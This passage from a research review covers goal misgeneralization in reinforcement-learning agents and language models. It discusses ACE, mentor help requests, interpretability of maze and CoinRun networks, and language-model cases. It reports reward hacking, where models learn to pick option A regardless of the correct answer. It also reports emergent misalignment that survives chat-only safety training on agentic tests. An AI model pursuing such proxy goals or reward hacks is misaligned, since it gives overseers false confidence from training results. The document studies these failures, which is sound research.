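The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates. They ran each agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. They compared the agents with a simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped, without using any input from the screen.

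The last column below is s = (p − b) / (1 − b), the formula from the section on lost skill, with the simple program's score as *b*. It roughly estimates how often each agent went for the coin instead of touching it by accident.

| Agent | Got the coin | Estimated share of levels in which it sought the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 22% |
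| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% | 36% |

The estimates have errors in both directions. The simple program doesn't avoid monsters, so it probably touches fewer coins by accident than a skilled agent that also ignores coins, which would make the estimates too high. Using the standard agent's 59.13% as the baseline would lower the last figure to 31%. But the formula also assumes that an agent always gets the coin when it tries to, which makes the estimates too low.

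#### Whether ACE solved the problem

The paper's full title claims to solve goal misgeneralization, and some of the evidence is good. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stopped short of a group of monsters, but the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them, ending the level before they could reach it. Both examples suggest that the ACE agent was pursuing the coin.

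But the scores don't support the word "solving". The ACE agent missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, compared with 40.9% for the standard agent, so about 70% of the failures remained. The researchers report a more than fourfold improvement because they first subtract the simple program's score from both agents' scores, which leaves gains of 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points. This comparison fairly measures how much more often the agent went for the coin, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to doing so reliably.

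The paper doesn't report the score of an agent trained with randomly placed coins and the true reward, which would show how much of the remaining 28.3% comes from difficult levels and how much from the wrong goal. It also doesn't count deaths separately from levels in which the agent ran past the coin. It describes the algorithm as proprietary and doesn't explain how it produces the two candidates, so other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

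This approach could help even a developer who had never suspected the proxy. One image shows the coin and the other shows the end of the level, so anyone who knew the purpose of the game could choose between them. The developer does need levels where the two goals diverge, though they can be unlabelled, and the intended goal has to be among the candidates.

The prudent agent doesn't need a human to choose between the goals, but averaging only works if an agent can serve both. In the dish game, where touching either object ends the episode, a mouse that valued each object at half a point would go to whichever was closer.

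#### Related methods outside games

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al., 2022) describes a similar method for classifying images and text. The method trains several classifiers that all do well on the original data but disagree on new, unlabelled data, then uses a few labels to choose among them.

They also calculated how many labels this takes. With *N* candidates, an allowed failure probability of δ, and a difference of Δ between the error rates of the best candidate and the next best, choosing the best requires

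m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels drawn at random from the new data. For two candidates and a 5% chance of failure, a difference of 0.5 requires about 35 labels, while a difference of 0.01 requires about 88,000. If the candidates disagree on only a few of the new examples, most random labels are wasted. The person in the CoinRun experiment could settle the matter with one answer because the two images showed a case where the candidates disagreed.

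Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, returned to the problem outside games. They point out that most research on misleading correlations uses some labelled examples that break the correlation. When no example breaks it, as in the ordinary CoinRun levels, the training data don't determine the correct answer. For such cases, they propose learning a set of concepts instead of one.

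*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that such methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. The 50 levels that ACE explored had randomly placed coins, like the levels in the final test. It isn't clear how well ACE would have worked if the coin had been away from the right-hand end in only a few of the 50.

### Asking for help after deployment

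If no level available before deployment distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy, searching or comparing levels cannot reveal which one the agent learned. The agent could still recognize an unfamiliar situation and hand control to someone who knows what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024).

The researchers trained one agent with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, and another with randomly placed coins. The second agent served as an expert supervisor. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each time step, it either acted by itself or asked the expert to choose the move. Because the cost of a supervisor's time varies by application, they compared methods at the same rate of asking.

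The simplest methods use the agent's uncertainty about its next move. A policy gives each possible move a probability, and the agent asks for help when, for example, its most likely move has a probability below a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels. They tried five measures of uncertainty, which did not differ significantly in performance. All five helped the agent get the coin more often than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely.

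#### Requests that came too late

The researchers watched the runs and found that the agent most often asked for help at the far right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. The researchers don't report what percentage of requests came too late.

In CoinRun, a late request for help can still be useful because the expert can take the agent back to the coin. That may explain why the methods improved the score at all. A late request would be useless in a task where mistakes are permanent, such as when a robot has already mixed the wrong chemicals.

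The timing makes sense if the agent's goal is to move right. The agent is uncertain about which move to make, not about which goal to pursue, and a coin in the middle of the level doesn't change the best way to move right. Suppose the agent gives "jump right" a probability of 0.95 whether or not there is a coin below it, and asks for help when no move reaches 0.6. It will jump over the coin without asking. At the wall, moving right no longer achieves anything, so the probabilities spread out until none reaches 0.6, and the agent asks. An agent that is confident about its moves may be pursuing the wrong goal, so this kind of trigger is poorly suited to goal misgeneralization.

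#### Detecting unusual screens

The researchers next tried to detect unusual observations directly. They used Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map familiar examples into as small a sphere as possible. The farther a new example is from the centre, the more unusual it is. They applied the method to the raw screen image in one version, and in the other to the numbers in the agent's network just before it chooses a move.

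Both versions did better than the uncertainty-based methods, though the one that used raw images was only slightly better. The researchers suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out against changes in the background, ground and monsters. The version that used the agent's network asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no relationship between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

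They then compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. It did significantly better than the methods based on uncertainty and about as well as those based on unusual observations. Random requests occur throughout a level, so the expert can often step in before the agent has passed the coin. A trigger that does no better than chance may still improve the score, but it can't be relied on to detect that the goal no longer fits the situation.

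#### How much better a trigger could be

The researchers trained two more programs directly on levels with randomly placed coins to find out what was possible. Each program learned when to use the ordinary agent's move and when to use the expert's. One received the screen as input, and the other received only the numbers from inside the ordinary agent's network. This method can't be used to prepare for an unknown change because it requires training on the change itself.

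Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone, but they chose different moments to ask:

| What the program saw | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The agent's internal numbers | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The first program asked the expert for help only when the coin was on the screen. The second tended to ask near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Many coins in these levels were on ledges, so a program could do well by having the expert make the jumps, even if it could not tell where the coin was.

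#### Tests in more environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 19 environments, including 11 Procgen games and five robot tasks. They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for deciding when an agent should hand over control. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again performed strongly.

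Measures of the agent's uncertainty did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the earlier CoinRun experiment. But the two studies tested different kinds of change. The later one changed the difficulty of the CoinRun test levels and didn't test a moved coin. An agent is likely to be unsure what to do in levels that are too hard for it, but an agent with a proxy goal may not be unsure. A trigger that works well when levels are too hard could therefore fail completely when the agent has a proxy goal.

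A developer can't tune a trigger's threshold on situations that haven't happened yet, so Danesh and colleagues simulated them. They trained a weaker copy of the agent, put it in the training environment, and let the original agent act as its expert. They chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. But the weaker copy struggles because it lacks skill, so tuning on it doesn't test whether the trigger can recognize an agent that plays well for the wrong goal. A developer would need a different kind of copy to simulate that.

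#### Whether the agent notices the coin at all

Trinh and colleagues conclude from their two specially trained programs that the ordinary agent's network doesn't represent the coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall, so an agent that moved right didn't need to track it. If the network discards information about the coin, no trigger based on the network can react to a coin in the wrong place.

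This has some wider support. Danesh and colleagues trained programs directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. In 15 of the 19 environments, programs that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal numbers or move probabilities. They infer that an agent that has only learned to act alone doesn't develop easily accessible information about when it needs help.

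The conclusion about the coin is still too strong for the evidence. The program that asked near ledges had found a good strategy, so it may have gained little from using a weak signal about the coin, even if there was one. It also had access only to the last stage of the network before the choice of move, and an earlier stage could have represented the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent, also trained only with the coin at the end of the level, missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin must have had some effect on that agent's network.

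## Looking inside the network for the goal

Trinh and colleagues concluded that the CoinRun agent's network doesn't represent the coin, but they examined only its last stage. Other researchers have looked further inside networks trained on CoinRun and the maze. If researchers could read an agent's goal from its network, testers would no longer have to guess which levels to build.

The network may not contain a goal to find. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the study that moved the coin, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour. They don't assume that the network stores the goal anywhere. An agent could run right in every level without any part of its network representing the right-hand end.

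The networks that play these games process the screen image in layers. Each layer applies a set of learned filters, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that roughly keeps the image's layout. The numbers are called activations. Researchers can record them, calculate how much each one contributes to the output, or change them and see what the agent does.

### A coin detector in an agent that ignored coins

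*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) was the first detailed study of a CoinRun network. It appeared before anyone had moved the coin, so it shows what a tester could have learned from inspection alone. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. Its network outputs a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the agent's chance of getting the coin, discounted for delay.

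They used a method called integrated gradients to find out which objects on the screen raised or lowered the value. Let A(x) be the activations of one layer for a screen image x, and let F be the calculation that turns those activations into the value. The contribution of each activation is

A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The method scales all the layer's activations up from zero to their actual size and averages how strongly the value responds to each one along the way. It then multiplies each average by the actual activation to get that activation's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the value for this image and the value when every activation in the layer is zero.

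Hilton and colleagues then combined the layer's 32 channels into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. One feature responded to coins and usually raised the value. Others responded to saws and enemies and usually lowered it. In one level the value jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step because the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

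When members of Langosco's group later ran the same published network on levels with randomly placed coins, the agent ran past the coin, just as their own agents did. Inspecting the network would have misled a tester. It turned up a working coin detector, and a reader in 2020 would probably have concluded from this that the agent was pursuing coins.

The analysis was correct. In ordinary levels, a coin on the screen means the agent is about to succeed, so detecting coins helps the network predict success. The network can use that information for its prediction without using it to choose moves.

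#### Clues to the proxy

Hilton and colleagues noticed that some objects contributed to the network's value estimate with an unexpected sign. Their best guess was that the network could not separate things that always occur together, such as coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and its predictions would be about the same.

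The same ambiguity later produced the wrong goal. Hilton and colleagues raised it as a reason to be careful with their method, but did not ask which of the two the agent was pursuing.

They also mapped where on the screen the coin feature responded. The left half of the map was mostly blank, because coins never appear there. But the feature responded strongly to a marker in the top-left corner that shows when the agent is moving right at full speed. The researchers attributed this to some features detecting unrelated things in different parts of the screen. In hindsight, a feature that combines coins with running right looks suspicious, but a tester would have had to pick it out from many other oddities.

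#### A test that nobody ran on the coin

Hilton and colleagues checked their labels by editing the network. If a unit of activation in the direction *v* signals a saw, the projection

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes that direction before the next layer can use it. They applied this edit to the feature for saws and, in a separate copy, to the feature for enemies moving left. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows how often each kind of obstacle caused a failure.

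| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly had the effects expected from the labels. But when the researchers made the saws invisible in the game itself, the saws caused the original network to fail in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

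They edited only the features for hazards. Editing the coin feature too would have been a good test for a proxy goal, because it works in ordinary levels and doesn't require anyone to think of moving the coin. If the agent had kept finishing levels without its coin detector, it could hardly have been relying on coins to find its way. The saw result suggests that the network might have had a second coin detector, which the test would have had to account for. Making the coin invisible in the game, as Shah and colleagues later did, avoids this problem and requires no access to the network.

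#### Diverse training and readable features

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in networks trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, training is diverse enough at the same level of abstraction as the features. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged, so networks trained on it should develop interpretable features for objects.

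To test this, they varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two networks for each. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features made sense, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows the averages of their results.

| Training levels | Solved, new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
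| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements behind it are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of training levels from the graphs they saw, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was obvious. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

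Even if it is true, it offers little protection against proxy goals. The network trained on varied levels had a readable coin feature and still ran past coins.

Members of Langosco's group repeated the analysis on levels with randomly placed coins. The coin generally no longer raised the network's value estimate, and no single feature picked out coins. Several features responded to coins together with saws or coloured ground, which suggests the original detector depended partly on the coin's usual surroundings. The result is hard to interpret because the levels came from the Procgen version of CoinRun, which looks slightly different from the version the network was trained on.

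### The critic suggested the wrong proxy

In a later version of their study, Langosco and colleagues looked for the proxy directly. Their agents have an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and the two share most of one network. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's moves to reinforce. The actor does not use those estimates to choose moves when the agent plays.

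The researchers collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's estimates for each group. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin, and sometimes also enemies and saws. The researchers often could not make sense of whether a pixel raised or lowered the estimate, so they looked only at the size of the effect. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. The comparison of averages was therefore more informative than the maps.

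The comparison shows that the critic does not depend on the coin. A tester could have made it before seeing the agent ignore a coin, but only by thinking to show the critic coins in unusual places. A tester who has thought of that can just as easily move the coin and let the agent play.

The critic's estimates also suggest the wrong proxy. They peak just before the end wall, so a tester who relied on them would conclude that the agent's goal is to reach the wall. But in the permeable-wall test, the agent ran through the wall and kept going while the critic's estimate fell. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as having learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

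The mismatch could arise because no agent could go past the wall in training, so nothing required the actor and the critic to agree about what lies beyond it. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. Checking the critic is therefore not enough to find out what influences an agent's behaviour. A tester should measure how the actor's move probabilities change, for example when a coin appears.

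### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines how a network's activations affect the moves of its agent, a mouse that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. The researchers focused on a point about halfway through, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total.

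They first moved the cheese around a maze and looked at the network's channels. In 11 of the 128 channels, the high activations moved with the cheese.

#### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel can follow the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To check whether the 11 channels affect behaviour, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with their activations from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved there.

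They did this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels carry the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests they also carry something else that affects the mouse's choice.

A broader version of the test gave weaker results. The researchers measured the average change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, using 11 randomly chosen channels for comparison.

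| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The 0.88% is higher than either figure for the random channels, but it would be close to zero if the 11 channels carried only the cheese's location. The researchers acknowledge that the result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on the mouse's moves. The average also doesn't show where the changes happen. Most squares in a corridor have only one sensible move, so even a large change at the decision square hardly affects the average.

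#### Sending the mouse somewhere else

The researchers next removed the cheese and tried to direct the mouse. In channel 55, one of the 11, they set a single activation to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a target square. The mouse often went to that part of the maze, but it sometimes ignored the target, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

To measure this, they used the probability that the mouse walks straight to the target, adjusted for the length of the path. If the path takes *n* steps and the mouse makes the right move at each with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is

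(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. On a 10-step path, a score of 0.695 means the mouse has a 0.695¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of making every move correctly. The mouse reaches the target more often than that because it can recover from a wrong move, but the score doesn't measure how often it arrives.

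Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also respond to cheese in ways that don't depend on the 11 channels. The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner, although the edits increased its chances of reaching the target at every distance.

#### What the study found out about the corner

All 11 channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal. The researchers did not find equivalent channels for the corner, but they did find a way to increase the mouse's preference for it. They recorded the network's activations for a maze, then recorded them again after changing the maze so that a path reached the extreme top right. Adding the difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

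This work confirmed a proxy that was already known from the mouse's behaviour. The mouse seeks cheese only in some mazes. As with CoinRun, a tester who started with the network could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion, in this case that the mouse always seeks cheese, because 11 channels follow the cheese and one of them can be used to steer the mouse.

### A goal or just a location

*Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023), a series of forum posts, presented the maze results before the paper came out. A reader objected to the description of channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, because the channel might just encode where the cheese is. If someone moves your keys, your belief about where they are changes, but you still want them as much as before.

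One of the researchers replied that any motivation must break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation on their own. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a location that changes with the cheese's position, and channel 55 belongs to that part. Another reply was that different channels seem to trigger the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of the cheese's location would not do.

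The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing a more capable agent's beliefs would control it. If an agent makes complicated plans, nobody can reliably predict how it will act on a false belief. The researcher agreed.

The experiments mostly support the reader's interpretation. When the researchers swapped in activations from another maze where the cheese was near the corner, the mouse went to that location. When the cheese in the other maze was far from the corner, the mouse ignored its location. The channels carried a location in both cases, so whether the mouse went there must have depended on something else.

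Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they examined it had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding an extra copy of the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. If the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, adding more of it should have had some effect.

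The dispute matters to testers because a location signal is present whether or not the agent pursues the object. Finding this signal shows that the agent could pursue the object, but testers still have to find out when it does.

### Where the wrong move appears

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later forum post, looks for the point in the same network where the mouse's preference for the corner takes effect. The post, which describes its findings as "nothing groundbreaking", examines the last convolutional layer, much closer to the choice of move.

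The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall. The mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in the first maze and right in the second. Channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second, and rotated versions of the mazes showed the same pattern. Channel 73 responded to "right" in the same way, and several other channels seemed to correspond to one or two directions.

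The researcher next tested whether these signals still indicated where the cheese was when it was outside its training region. The test used mazes in which the mouse was at a decision square and channel 73 was strongly active.

| Position of the cheese | Cheese was to the right | Mouse went right |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 98% |
| Outside the training region | 33% | 98% |

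So the mouse followed the signal equally often in both cases, but outside the training region the signal usually pointed to the corner instead of the cheese. The results for channel 121 were similar. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is inside the training region, and the researcher did not correct for this.

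To show that the signal causes the behaviour, the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. Of all the mazes, 15.7% changed from failure to success and 3.5% from success to failure.

This edit shows that the wrong goal passes through a few identifiable channels, but it doesn't repair the network, since a mouse without an "up" signal would presumably do worse in mazes where it needs to go up. A channel that means "go up" is also almost an output of the network, so finding it shows where the wrong decision appears, not where the network makes it. The researcher says the open question is why these channels respond to the route to the corner at all. One guess in the post is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about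 cheese, and training ended before the old habit disappeared.

The post proposes that many parts of the network each make a particular move more likely and that the last layers add up these effects. A commenter pointed out that this fits shard theory, the view that an agent consists of several motivational circuits, each active in certain situations. Such circuits would explain why the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, also found that agents in a simple environment usually pursued a mixture of goals, but the agents' choice between them was often inexplicable.

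### An agent with several targets

A master's student at the University of Cape Town has since studied a network trained on Heist, the Procgen game that Langosco and colleagues adapted into their keys-and-chests environment. The maze has only one object to find, but in Heist the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem.

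The student tested the trained agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Like the agent in keys and chests, it kept collecting keys when they had no use.

In its later layers, the network used the same channels for all four objects, and only the strength of the activations differed. It had no separate "blue key channel" like the cheese channels in the maze network. When the student put different objects in the same place and followed the channels over time, their activity had almost the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

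Adding the same number to every activation in a layer changed the agent's target, but the agent could still find its way around the maze. It went to the green key first in 94% of trials when 4.8 was added, and to the red key first in 52% when 5.8 was subtracted.

The student suggests that strongly negative activations mark areas that the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects each object, the activations around it rise towards zero. In one channel the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Raising all the activations therefore makes the game look further along than it is, and the agent moves on to a later key. By the same reasoning, lowering them should have made the agent keep to the blue key, so the result for the red key remains unexplained.

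Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms made the agent always go to the remaining arm, although nothing blocked the others, which supports this explanation. This is better evidence than the experiments that pushed the activations to extreme values, because zero is within their normal range. All the evidence comes from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single point in its training.

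The study is a reason not to assume that a method that worked on one network will work on another. The maze and Heist networks have similar designs and play related games, but they represent their targets differently. An agent may still be pursuing an object even if a tester finds no channel for it.

### Policies that people can read

All the networks described so far needed special methods to interpret. An alternative is to train a policy that people can read directly. *SYMPOL* (Marton et al., 2024) does this by using reinforcement learning to train a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules.

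They trained one such tree in a small grid game where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. The agent solved the game every time. When the researchers printed its rules, they saw that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, which happened to lead to the goal. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as the rules had suggested. After they retrained it on randomized levels, it solved those too.

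Here, unlike in CoinRun and the maze, inspection revealed the proxy before a behavioural test did. The researchers had some idea what to look for, since they had chosen a game with a fixed goal in order to study goal misgeneralization. But a tester who had never suspected wall-following could have found it in the printed rules.

Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found a similar case in the Atari game Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained agents whose decisions pass through a list of named quantities, such as the positions of the ball and the two paddles. They found that their agent relied on the position of the opponent's paddle, which is normally a good guide to where the ball is because the opponent follows the ball. People had trained agents on Pong for years without noticing this shortcut.

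These policies are readable because their inputs already have meanings, as in the rule "if there is a wall ahead, turn". The CoinRun agent instead receives 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers that describe pixel colours, and a tree that compared them one at a time would be as hard to understand as a network. The Pong method avoids this problem by using a separate program to find the objects on the screen. Somebody has to build that program, and the policy can use only its output.

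A decision tree can also be too large for a person to read. A tree that tests up to *d* conditions before each move can have up to 2ᵈ rules. Five conditions give at most 32 rules, which a person can read in a few minutes, but 15 give up to 32,768, which is also the number of activations in the layer of the maze network where the researchers looked for a representation of the cheese.

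## What wider tests and broader training show in language models

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to follow instructions, solve problems and behave well. Like the CoinRun agent, it can succeed throughout this training by relying on something that later stops working. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers an advantage over those who study game agents. But a model may also recognize that it is being tested, a difficulty that doesn't arise with an agent in a maze.

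### A model that asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues found an early example of goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten example dialogues, which served as training in place of weight updates. In each dialogue, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the unknown values before answering.

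The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher correctly handled those with one and three unknowns. But when the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the result, 8, only after the user had answered its question. The prompt had instructed it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

Gopher got the sum right, so this was not a capability failure. The intended goal was to find the value with as few questions as possible, but Gopher behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first. Expressions without unknowns distinguish the two goals because they require no questions.

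Every example in the prompt had the same number of unknowns. Testing with zero unknowns exposed the proxy, but testing with one or three did not, because the model would ask a question under either goal. A tester therefore has to vary a constant feature far enough that the two goals lead to different behavior, as with the ratio of keys to chests. Someone who had never suspected the proxy could still have found it, since zero is an obvious extreme to try.

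### Correct answers that were always option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A, so a model could earn the full reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained other copies of the models on the same questions with the answers shuffled, then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

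Here the correct answer corresponds to the coin, and option A corresponds to the right-hand end of the level. A question distinguishes choosing the correct answer from choosing A if its answer is B, C or D, which is true of about three quarters of the questions in the test.

Many of the models learned the proxy of choosing A. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, got 82% of the test right after training with shuffled answer positions, but only 31% after training with the correct answer always at A. Its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, accuracy fell from about 67% to 26%, and the share of A answers rose from 33% to 99%.

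These figures also help to distinguish the proxy from lost skill. Suppose that a quarter of the correct answers are at A, and that a model chooses A in all of those cases and whenever it is wrong. Then

share of A answers = 0.25 + (1 − accuracy)

so the two figures add up to 1.25. For both models they do (0.94 + 0.31 and 0.99 + 0.26), which means that almost all the mistakes were choices of A. A model that had lost its skill and guessed at random would score about 0.25 on each, for a total of 0.5.

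#### Working out the answer and choosing another

The written reasoning provides further evidence. In one test question, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated that one juice box costs $2 more than another, but it chose option A even though 2 was option D.

Mishra and colleagues measured how often this happened in two ways. A program checked for responses in which the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong. Another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table shows the averages for the Qwen2.5 models, first after shuffled training and then after A-only training.

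| Model size | Right number, wrong option | Right reasoning according to the judge, wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5% → 4.9% | 21.7% → 17.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.2% → 28.6% | 11.4% → 42.7% |
| 3 billion | 0% → 19.3% | 5.7% → 65.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.2% → 4.4% | 4.0% → 10.1% |
| 14 billion | 0.2% → 1.7% | 2.5% → 5.4% |

The two measures differ widely for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the judge found the mismatch in over a fifth of the smallest model's answers even after shuffled training. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both measures rise sharply for the two middle sizes.

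A model that writes down the right number and then chooses A can clearly solve the problem, so it meets even the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent may not meet it, because it might not have recognized a misplaced coin.

The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept choosing the right answer despite receiving the same rewards, perhaps because a shortcut earns little extra reward for a model that already solves nearly every problem. Size doesn't guarantee this, since Llama 3.1 8B followed the proxy and was larger than some of the models that didn't. The first stage of training may also have encouraged the proxy, because the models had to answer with a single letter and no working.

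#### Retraining and its side effects

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some returned almost to normal on maths questions, while others still favoured A.

The habit had also spread beyond maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology, logic and management, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 27% of the time after shuffled training and 77% after A-only training. After the extra training, two of its three copies still chose A about 84% of the time. A developer who retested only the maths could have missed this.

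Another test asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, the affected Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 attempts, and in 70% after retraining. When killing was option B, the model never chose it. Swapping the options showed that the model was following the option's position, not a preference for murder. The test used a single prompt, and most of the larger models hardly ever chose the harmful option.

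A tester who knew nothing about the proxy would probably still have caught it, because every correct answer in the key was A. The researchers chose an obvious shortcut on purpose. They compared only two extremes, with correct answers all at A or all shuffled, so the experiment has no equivalent of CoinRun's test with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels.

### Safety training that covers only some situations

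Real training data are more varied than this, but they can still leave out the situations that matter. In an Anthropic experiment, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and others, November 2025), models had learned reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and had also begun to misbehave more widely. According to a summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), after safety training on chat-like prompts, the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task with tools.

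Here the intended goal is behaving well everywhere, and the proxy is behaving well in chats. An agentic task, like a distinguishing level in CoinRun, can show which one the model learned. The case only partly matches CoinRun, because flawed rewards had first taught the models to cheat. The later safety training is a closer match, since its feedback could be correct on every prompt without showing how the model should behave elsewhere.

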